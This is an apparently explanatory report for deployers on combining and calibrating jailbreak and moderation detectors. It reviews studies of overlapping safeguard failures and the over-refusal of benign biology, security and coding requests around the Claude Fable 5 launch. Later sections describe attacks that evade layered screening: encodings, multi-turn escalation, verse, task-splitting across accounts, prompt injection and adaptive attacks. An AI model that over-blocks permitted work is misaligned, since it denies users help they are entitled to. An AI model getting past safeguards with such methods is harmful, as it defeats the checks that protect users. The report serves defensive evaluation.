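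The joint misses were misleading for another reason. On 800 shared prompts, the perplexity-style filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this by also sending the prompts to the unprotected model, which they recommend for any such test. The comparison also showed that block rates can mislead. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts used on Llama 2, but this hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

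### The same safeguard against different attacks

The next table gives the attack success rate for Vicuna with each safeguard on its own.

| Safeguard | Sentence search | Attacking language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt encouraging refusals | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Perplexity-style filter | 72% | 24% |
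| Altered copies and voting | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the sentence search, but it let through 19% of the attacks written by the language model. The language model tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the sentence search, so a larger number of attempts can't explain its success. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard model recognised the recombined sentences as a jailbreak but missed the rewritten requests because they resembled harmless ones.

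The guard model's 19% is also close to the unprotected model's 22%, so the guard may have provided very little protection against the second attack. This comparison is approximate because the searches were separate.

The system prompt had the opposite pattern. It was useless against the sentence search but cut the other attack's success rate to 7%. A deployer who tested only against the sentence search would keep the guard model and discard the prompt, although the two might work well together. The study did not test attacks on the two combined.

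The contrast was even sharper with machine-made suffixes, which are strings of characters added to a request. The perplexity-style filter blocked all 100 prompts with a suffix and none of 100 fluent prompts from the sentence search.

The middle-layer probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of 300 prompts from the sentence search against Vicuna, because the attack had moved every score below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' probe did better, but the results don't conflict, since that probe reads every layer of a different model and faced jailbreak attempts written by people.

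The early-layer probe was a poor detector even without an attack. It was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had partly learned to recognise a prompt's source or topic.

The thresholds transferred badly too. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak benchmark. Those prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on pupils' questions would probably be lower, but it could still be very different from the 1% a vendor reports.

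The automated grader that labelled answers as harmful was imperfect. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a member of their own team check a sample without seeing its labels. Even where the grader had given the same label five times, the reviewer agreed on only 63 of 80 answers. This much disagreement is not enough to explain a drop from 74% to 3%, but it means that differences of a few points in the table mean little.

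### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also used the sentence search to attack combinations of safeguards around Vicuna. In the "predicted" column, a request counts as vulnerable only if the attacker had beaten each safeguard in the combination separately.

| Combination | Best safeguard alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity-style filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
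| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token statistic and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than the better of its two safeguards alone. Six safeguards together did somewhat better, but the improvement was less than half of what the separate tests predicted. With the guard model included, the differences were too small to interpret.

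Much of the predicted improvement for the pairs probably came from chance, because an attack that fails on one run may succeed on the next. By the formula above, two runs that each have a 74% success rate, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Combining the results of separate tests would therefore produce an apparent seven-point improvement even with no safeguards.

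The results for Llama 2 were similar. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the best safeguard alone let through 5.3%. With all seven safeguards, the sentence search failed in all 300 attempts, but the system also refused every harmless prompt in the test.

False refusals were more common than predicted on Vicuna as well. The study counted a false refusal whenever a harmless request got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. The unprotected model refused 8% of the benchmark's 100 harmless prompts. Combining the seven safeguards' separate results gave an estimate of 60%, but the system with all seven refused 83%.

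No safeguard had refused the extra 23 prompts on its own. The system prompt adds instructions and the voting defence alters the request, so these two safeguards change how the model generates its answer. Together they produced refusals that neither caused alone. On 400 harmless prompts from a set designed to test for excessive refusals, the estimate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%.

Everyday questions would produce far fewer refusals. Two detectors that only return scores should not interact in this way. If a moderation API and a jailbreak classifier check the same unaltered text, neither affects the other's score, so a deployer can calculate their combined false positive rate from each detector's results on each request. This doesn't work if the application changes what a later check receives, for example by removing part of a message or adding a warning to the prompt.

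These results have a narrow scope. Both target models are small and old, every attack used a single message, and none of the seven safeguards was a commercial moderation API. The method is also least informative for strong safeguards, because they produce too few misses to compare.

### Why different methods can help

That study can't show which kinds of detector work best together, because most of its safeguards did so little against the sentence search. Yang provides clearer evidence from a related problem, deciding whether an AI agent should be allowed to take an action such as deleting a database. Yang compared a set of 174 rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, with language models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

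One judge missed 59 of the 560 actions. A second judge caught 30 of those 59, while the rules caught 52, even though the rules missed more actions overall (75, compared with 59 for each judge). The correlation between the two judges' misses works out at about 0.43, while the correlation between the rules' misses and the first judge's was close to zero.

Yang found that a DeepSeek model tended to miss the same actions as the judges from other vendors. A second guard model from a different supplier may therefore add less protection than a deployer would expect.

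Improving a detector can also leave the combined system no better. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the share of actions that the rules failed to stop from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Yang's result does not show that simple rules work in general. The main rules missed 53% of actions from areas they did not cover. On a dataset from another research team, the overlap between the rules and the judges was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Nobody adapted an attack to the rules, and an attacker who knew them could write an action that matches none. Yang therefore concludes only that the tests detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, not that their misses are independent.

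### A moderation API with a jailbreak layer

A moderation API and a jailbreak layer should often miss different things. Only the jailbreak layer is likely to flag the role-play request for a history essay, and only the API is likely to flag a plainly worded threat.

But some disguises can defeat both detectors. Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on harmful requests containing words drawn with keyboard characters. The median detector caught only 11.6% of these prompts, and 17 of the 19 detectors caught fewer than half. Two detectors with the median rate would together miss about 77%, even if they never caught the same prompt. The two detectors that did well also flagged most of the harmless prompts written this way.

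A second detector can help much more when it looks for something the first was not designed to find. In the same study, PIGuard, a dedicated prompt injection detector, caught 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. General-purpose models caught at most 69.2%, but Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harm, not injections, so asking about injections might narrow the gap.

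These results suggest that the overlap between a moderation API and a jailbreak layer depends heavily on the type of attack. An average over all attacks could hide the cases where the second detector is valuable and those where it adds nothing.

*RealHarm* comes close to measuring this pair. It ran Microsoft's Prompt Shields on users' messages before the company's general content checks, and counted a conversation as detected if either service flagged it. The combination detected 33 of 68 real failures and wrongly flagged one of the corrected conversations. The results do not show how many of the 33 each service caught, so it is unclear how much Prompt Shields added. There may have been few attacks for it to detect, because only about 15% of the incidents involved intentional abuse.

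We also can't use detectors' separate scores to work out how much a second one adds. *MoJE* (2024) compared OpenAI's moderation service and Azure AI Content Safety on the same jailbreak datasets. Azure detected more attacks on two of the datasets, while OpenAI's service did relatively poorly on all of them. But if one detector catches 40% of attacks and another catches 70%, the pair could catch anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how many attacks both catch.

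### Testing a pair before relying on it

A deployer can measure the overlap by sending the same attacks to both detectors and recording both results, even when one has already flagged the prompt. The invented figures below are for 200 attacks on the study assistant.

| | Jailbreak layer catches | Jailbreak layer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation API catches | 110 | 10 |
| Moderation API misses | 50 | 30 |

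Adding the jailbreak layer to the API catches another 50 attacks, but adding the API to the jailbreak layer catches only 10 more. Multiplying their miss rates would predict 16 joint misses instead of 30. The API might still be worth having for its content scores, but would be hard to justify as a defence against these attacks. With only 200 attacks, the uncertainty range for the API's extra 5% is about 3% to 9%, so the deployer would need a larger test to estimate its contribution precisely, especially for individual attack types.

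The deployer should also send the same prompts to the model without either detector, to see which ones would have worked. Testing both detectors on a separate set of harmless requests from the application's own traffic will show how many extra pupils the second one would block.

The deployer then needs to attack the complete system, with the same order of checks, thresholds and error handling as the live application. Attacking the best single safeguard with the same effort makes the comparison fair. The test should include more than one kind of attack, since the guard model's result in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study depended so much on the attacker.

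The result also depends on how many times the test is repeated. Two runs against unprotected Llama 2 had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher one. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded. The estimates varied too much to show whether any pair of safeguards was more correlated than repeated runs against the unprotected model.

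A deployer using a hosted model should arrange this testing with the provider first, because the provider could mistake it for a real attack and cut off access.

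## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

A test set usually contains a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, so a detector can look far more reliable in testing than it is in use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it raises 950 correct flags and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct.

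If 100 of the study assistant's one million daily requests are attacks, the same detector correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

### Why rare attacks lead to mostly false flags

The share of flags that are real depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f, and the share of requests that are attacks, a:

share of real flags = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

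When attacks are this rare, improving the detection rate hardly helps. Catching every attack would add only five true flags a day. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false flags a day and raise the share of flags that are real attacks to about 8.7%.

A cascade can also help. The table assumes that its second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

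| Setup | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positive rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% false positive rate | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1% false positive rate, then second check | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% |

If each reviewer read 240 flags a day, the first setup would need about 42 reviewers and the last would need two or three. But overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%.

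The 5% must be measured on requests that the first detector flagged. A vendor's false positive rate on ordinary traffic is likely to be too low here, because different detectors often wrongly flag the same harmless questions.

Even in the last setup, about 85% of flags are false. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a polite request to rephrase, but such flags would be a poor basis for suspending a pupil's account.

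### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to block a harmless request. The next table compares three thresholds for one detector, using invented figures. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors per day, counting each wrong block as 1 and each miss as 20, 100 or 1,000.

| Threshold | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
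|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 9,999 | 10,099 | 10,499 | **14,999** |
| 0.80 | 15 | 1,000 | 1,300 | **2,500** | 16,000 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 100 | **900** | 4,100 | 40,100 |

Few companies can put an exact price on a missed attack, but they can compare neighbouring rows. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 25 more attacks and blocks 900 more harmless requests, which is 36 wrong blocks for each extra attack caught. Lowering it further to 0.50 adds about 900 wrong blocks for each extra attack caught. A deployer who would accept 36 wrong blocks per extra attack but not 900 should choose 0.80.

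Estimates of the harm from a missed attack should account for the other safeguards. If the model refuses three-quarters of the attacks that reach it, a missed attack does, on average, a quarter of the harm of a harmful answer. The harm from a wrong block depends on what the user sees. An error message in the middle of exam revision is worse than a slightly weaker answer.

If a detector's score were the true probability p that a request is an attack, the deployer could calculate the threshold directly. Blocking is worthwhile when:

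p > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, the threshold would be a 1/101 probability of attack, or about 1%. But raw scores are rarely true probabilities for the deployer's traffic. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests gives a request a score of 0.99, meaning that attacks outnumbered harmless requests by 99 to 1 among training examples with that score. If only one in 10,000 of the deployer's requests is an attack, a request with the same score has about a 1% chance of being one. The deployer should therefore count the classifier's mistakes on its own traffic before interpreting the scores.

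### Different thresholds for different categories

A moderation API with 13 categories needs more than one threshold, because the scores and the consequences of errors vary between categories. For the study assistant, a false flag for self-harm might add a helpline number that the pupil did not need, while a miss could leave a pupil in danger without help, which justifies a low threshold. The threshold for violence should be much higher, because history lessons would otherwise trigger it often.

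False positives also add up across categories. If each of the 13 categories wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, the system could block up to 1.3% of them, or about 13,000 requests a day. The deployer can first set a false-positive limit for the whole system, then give more of it to the categories where a miss would do the most harm.

Each category can have several thresholds too. The system might add the helpline number at a self-harm score of 0.2 and also alert a member of staff at 0.7.

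### Calibrating on harmless traffic

The most reliable way to set a false positive rate is to score a large sample of the application's own requests. Suppose the deployer scores 100,000 requests and wants to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless ones. It sorts the requests by score, has someone read the few hundred with the highest scores, and removes any real attacks. A threshold just below the 100th-highest remaining score flags 100 harmless requests, or 0.1%. The deployer should check the result on a second sample, since a threshold usually looks slightly better on the data used to choose it.

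A small sample cannot confirm a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of n harmless requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1%. A 1% rate would mean up to 10,000 wrong flags a day on the study assistant's traffic. A sample from another source may not help either. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their probe's threshold failed to transfer between datasets.

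An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a serious problem for one group of users. If 4% of requests concern history and all the false alarms are for those requests, an overall rate of 0.1% means the application blocks 2.5% of history questions. The sample should cover every subject, language and age group, and the deployer should calculate the rate for each.

Finally, the deployer tests the detector on a set of attacks at the chosen threshold. If it misses too many, the deployer may need a better detector, because lowering the threshold will bring back the false flags.

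### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a wide safety margin, a very different choice from the one a homework application would make. It blocked some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
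| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

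"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders can benefit. Anthropic classifies a request as prohibited when it thinks it would help attackers much more than defenders, although defenders also regularly do some of the prohibited work.

In the high-risk class, a security tester with a client's permission and a criminal can send exactly the same request. A classifier that reads only the request will give both the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking and whether they have authorisation. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved professionals fewer restrictions, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Attackers should be rarer among approved users, so a flag on an approved user is more likely to be false.

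The safety margin blocks much of the low-risk class and some benign work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. A trick that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may only unlock something harmless that the margin was blocking.

Anthropic also wanted to release the model's other abilities without waiting for more precise classifiers. At launch, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. This does less harm to a wrongly flagged user than a refusal would. If a miss could contribute to a major cyberattack, a wide margin is a reasonable choice, though Anthropic has published no figures for the harm from misses or wrong blocks.

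At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over people who never mention cybersecurity or biology and people who work on them every day.

### What programmers, defenders and teachers lost

Security researchers objected almost immediately to Fable's guardrails. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post (The Context, *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It*, 2026). Another researcher found that even asking for a code review set off the safeguards (Franceschi-Bicchierai, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*).

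Franceschi-Bicchierai also quotes someone in the field who agreed with Anthropic. Suiche, who works at the security start-up Tolmo, thinks it is better to catch too much at release and relax the rules later.

The complaints went beyond cybersecurity. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that the model was refusing harmless questions from customers. According to Silicon Canals, it could not explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

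Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic knew the safeguards would block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements. But when Anthropic brought the model back in July, it added a new classifier, trained after a report of a bypass, and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. Users had already found the first release too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

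These complaints describe two different problems. The classifier makes a mistake under Anthropic's own policy when it blocks debugging, but it works as Anthropic intended when it blocks an authorised penetration test. A more accurate classifier would not prevent the second kind of block unless the policy also changed. A deployer reviewing its own false alarms should record the two separately.

A small outside test gives some idea of the scale of false alarms in biology. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sent 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 15 in each of eight subjects.

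| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked 36% of them, but that figure depends on which subjects the tester chose, so it is a poor guide to the block rate in ordinary traffic. The school biology result is more informative. Even with only 15 questions, it suggests that the classifier was blocking at least about 80% of questions like these, which included one on natural selection in giraffes. A study assistant built on this version would have been nearly useless for biology homework.

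The zero for computer security does not contradict the security researchers, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from reviewing code. The test also ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each block appeared as an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. This error can stop a larger automated task, so a deployer should check what its own application does after a block before assuming that blocks cause little disruption.

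*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully test the model because it refused prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A deployer that compares models without recording fallbacks could measure the older model by mistake.

### How Anthropic narrowed the blocks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic changed the safeguards in August.

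Researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

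A higher threshold would have let through more school biology, but also more dangerous requests with similar scores. Retraining can produce a classifier that separates the two. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 85% reduction came with more misses.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with changes to the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in false positives in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session in another. These figures measure different things, because an intervention can be correct. Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. If such searches had caused 30 of every 100 earlier interventions, the rule alone would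 account for half of a 60% drop, with no improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

The new rule does not cover compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in these programs because attackers are more likely to work without the source code.

The *System Card* also describes a useful way to measure wrong blocks. Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, and counted how many the classifiers would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Users often stop asking questions they have learned a system will block, so the false positive rate in its own logs looks lower than it really is. Sampling traffic from other models avoids this common problem.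 However, the language model that picks out the sessions can also misjudge what counts as defensive.

Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so a miss could do more harm. Anthropic therefore kept a wide margin and did not use all of the improvement in accuracy to reduce false alarms.

### When a vendor updates its detector

A threshold can stop working even if the deployer changes nothing, which is why OpenAI warns about recalibration after upgrades. Suppose the study assistant blocks violence scores above 0.80, which flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If an update raises the scores slightly and 0.3% of those requests now exceed 0.80, the application will block another 2,000 harmless requests a day.

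A downward shift is harder to notice. More attacks get through, but the attackers will not report them, and the lower number of flags may look like an improvement.

OpenAI's sample code requests "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can point to a new model after an update. The sample result contains the same name, so logging it might not show the change. OpenAI has also published information on a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A deployer should check whether it can pin that version, meaning request it directly.

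Pinning the main model does not necessarily fix the classifiers around it. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 in both July and August while the model kept its name. The deployer can't prevent such changes, but it can detect them and adjust with a procedure like this:

1. Pin the detector's version if the vendor allows it, and log the version and date with every score.
2. Build a reference set from the application's own traffic, with personal details removed. It might contain 20,000 harmless requests across all subjects and 500 attacks of several types, with labels checked by people.
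3. Send a few hundred of these items to the live service every day. Their text never changes, so a clear shift in their scores points to a change by the vendor and not to a new topic in lessons.
4. When a new version appears, run the old and new versions on the whole reference set. Adjust the new thresholds to give the same false positive rate as before, then compare detection rates in each category.
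5. Read the requests on which the two versions disagree, and correct any wrong labels.
6. Run the new version on live traffic for a week without letting it block anything. If the results hold up, switch a small share of users first and keep the old version available.

A new version can appear better simply because its scores are higher, which is why step 4 matters. In this invented comparison, the deployer first keeps the old threshold and then adjusts it.

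| Version and threshold | Harmless requests flagged, of 20,000 | Attacks caught, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.80 | 20 (0.1%) | 400 (80%) |
| New, 0.80 | 60 (0.3%) | 430 (86%) |
| New, 0.88 | 20 (0.1%) | 405 (81%) |

When both versions are set to the same false positive rate, the new one catches only five more attacks than the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The new version seems to catch many more at the old threshold, but it also triples the false alarms there. The deployer has little reason to switch quickly unless the vendor is about to retire the old version.

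## Attacks that get past layered screening

Adjusting a threshold helps only when attacks score higher than harmless requests. Some attacks score low because the detector can't read them, receives only part of the request, or had nothing similar in its training data. The reason an attack scores low determines which checks it gets past.

### Text that the model can read and the checker can't

The main model is usually much larger than the detectors around it and can often interpret text that they can't. An attacker can encode a request, write it in unusual characters or put the words in an image. The input check finds nothing harmful, but the model interprets the request and answers it. If the model also disguises its answer, the output check can miss it too.

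Normalising the text only helps with disguises that the deployer anticipated. In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, Timm and colleagues transformed requests in 17 ways, including encodings, translations and images of text. They used at most one transformation per attack, because combinations tended to produce prompts that the model couldn't read either. This restricts attackers, but probably less with each new generation of models. A deployer that upgrades its main model but not its detectors could therefore weaken its screening.

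Timm and colleagues recommend adding checks that don't depend on the visible text, such as activation probes. Monitoring the model's hidden reasoning may also reveal a harmful answer before the model encodes it. Deployers who use hosted models usually can't do either. They can decode the formats they know and treat unreadable text as suspicious, though for the study assistant this would sometimes flag computer code or a page of chemical formulas.

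### Harmful aims spread over several messages

A multi-turn attack builds up over a conversation, so a check that scores one message at a time is unlikely to recognise it. A detector that reads the whole conversation has the necessary information, but must still determine when a gradual change of subject has gone too far.

For the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran a total of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against three of the models.

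| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Across all 15 models, the success rate of multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Grok's rate was about 43% with reasoning on, so a deployer could roughly halve the rate by enabling that mode.

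The rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models were lower in the multi-turn tests, by 35 points for Nova Lite. Extra turns alone can't make a model safer, because an attacker could always stop after the first message. The drop suggests that the two sets of tests differed in difficulty, so the gap between a model's two rates doesn't measure only the effect of extra turns.

The multi-turn figures are also less precise than you would expect from the number of attacks. Each model faced about 466 attacks on average, but these came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within a conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. A difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

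According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), most of the multi-turn results came from five strategies: role-play, ambiguous context, rewording a request after a refusal, breaking a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Within each strategy, Conley and Chang found a gap of about 80 to 89 points between the most and least vulnerable models. A deployer therefore can't assume a strategy that fails against one model will fail against another.

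Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which applied to eight of the 15 models. That rule would miss a model that did equally badly on both tests, so a deployer should also look at the rates themselves.

The tests cover the models without a deployer's own instructions or filters. They show how much a jailbreak layer may have to catch in long conversations, but not how well any particular layer would catch it.

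### Tasks split between sessions and accounts

A pupil who wants the study assistant to write her coursework could ask for an introduction on Monday, a paragraph about causes on Tuesday and a conclusion on Wednesday, starting a new chat each time. Each looks like an ordinary request for help with a short piece of writing, and no check examines all three together. She could also split the task among friends who have their own accounts.

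An attacker can divide a dangerous task into harmless parts in the same way. This gets past every check that works on a single request or conversation, however accurate, because the text it receives doesn't contain the evidence. Lowering the threshold would mostly flag other people's harmless questions. To find the pattern, the deployer has to link requests over time through offline monitoring. Neither Cisco's nor FAR.AI's tests included attacks split between accounts, so they don't show how often this works.

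Detectors can also lack information about the user, so no threshold can separate an authorised security tester from a criminal who sends the same request. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing its defences.

### Unfamiliar languages, styles and media

Detectors and refusal training both rely on examples, and they tend to do worse on kinds of text that were rare among those examples. An attacker can therefore write a request openly in a language that was rare among them, and a classifier might give it a low score even though a speaker of that language could understand it immediately.

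According to The Indian Express, researchers in Italy used verse and metaphor to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, says nearly any change of style could do the same.

An Anthropic spokesperson says that bypassing one of Claude's layers doesn't bypass the others. This is reasonable when the layers check different text. A request written as a poem may get past an input classifier, but if the model answers in plain prose, an output check can assess the answer without interpreting the poem.

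Images and recordings create similar gaps when a moderation service covers them only partly or not at all. For unfamiliar languages, the study assistant's deployer could translate messages into a language that its detectors handle well. It should score both the original and the translation, because translation can lose the slang or tone that made a message threatening.

### Material that arrives through tools and documents

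A prompt injection carried by a page never passes through the check on the user's message, and a content check on the page may find nothing harmful, as with the hidden pancake recipe. The underlying weakness is that language models have trouble separating instructions from data, as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* explains. Timm and colleagues add that models sometimes treat information from tools as more authoritative than the user's messages.

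Even Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's tracker, failed in 2.3% of cases. That rate may be too high for an assistant that can send emails or change records.

iAfrica reports a warning from Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter that attackers are using long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. A detector trained mainly on short, obvious commands could miss them. Gray Swan also carries out private evaluations for AI developers, but it funds its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy (Gray Swan, 2026).

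### Attacks tuned to the checker

An adaptive attacker learns something about a detector's limits from each blocked or successful request, and can keep revising the attempt until it scores below the threshold. This can defeat a detector that did well on a standard test. Using a downloadable guard model with its default settings makes the problem worse, because an attacker can study the same model without appearing in the deployer's logs.

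Adding layers makes a successful attack harder to find, but not impossible. Researchers have beaten pipelines with several checks by defeating one stage at a time. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an update from FAR.AI, reports that the organisation's testers bypassed all the real-time safeguards around GPT-5 before its release, although OpenAI addressed the weakness in time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says that his team has found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it has tested, but that finding them has become much harder.

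### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard is an attempt to measure that difficulty, and is the source of the universal jailbreak counts given earlier for Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues tested each model through its provider's API in June and July 2026, with the provider's safeguards in place but no deployer filters.

Of the 67 building blocks, 23 are ways of presenting the harmful request, such as role-play, and 21 add supporting material, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 transform the text, and six are follow-up messages written in advance. The 1,500 attacks in the study are a tiny sample of the more than 100 million valid combinations.

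To save money, they tested the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of the five domains. An attack that worked on at least four of the eight went on to 24 new requests in that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, it went on to the full set of 72, where it needed 54 successes to reach the 75% threshold. The first stage should reject few good attacks, since one with a 75% success rate has about a 97% chance of passing it.

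| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The random and expert-built attacks exposed weaknesses in much the same places, but the expert-built ones worked far more often. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

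*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds the two counts, giving 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. The word "distinct" overstates how different the attacks are, because many share techniques and a single fix might stop a group of them.

Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none in any domain.

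The true counts may be higher than those in the table. Timm and colleagues used graders based on a language model to judge the answers, then checked the results against human judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those rates, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, so it would not count as universal.

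Biology was the worst affected, because the graders missed a third of the successful attacks there. If they missed that many for every technique, a technique that worked on every request would score only about 67%. The ten jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 show that some techniques can still reach 75%, but finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence of security in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of successful attacks.

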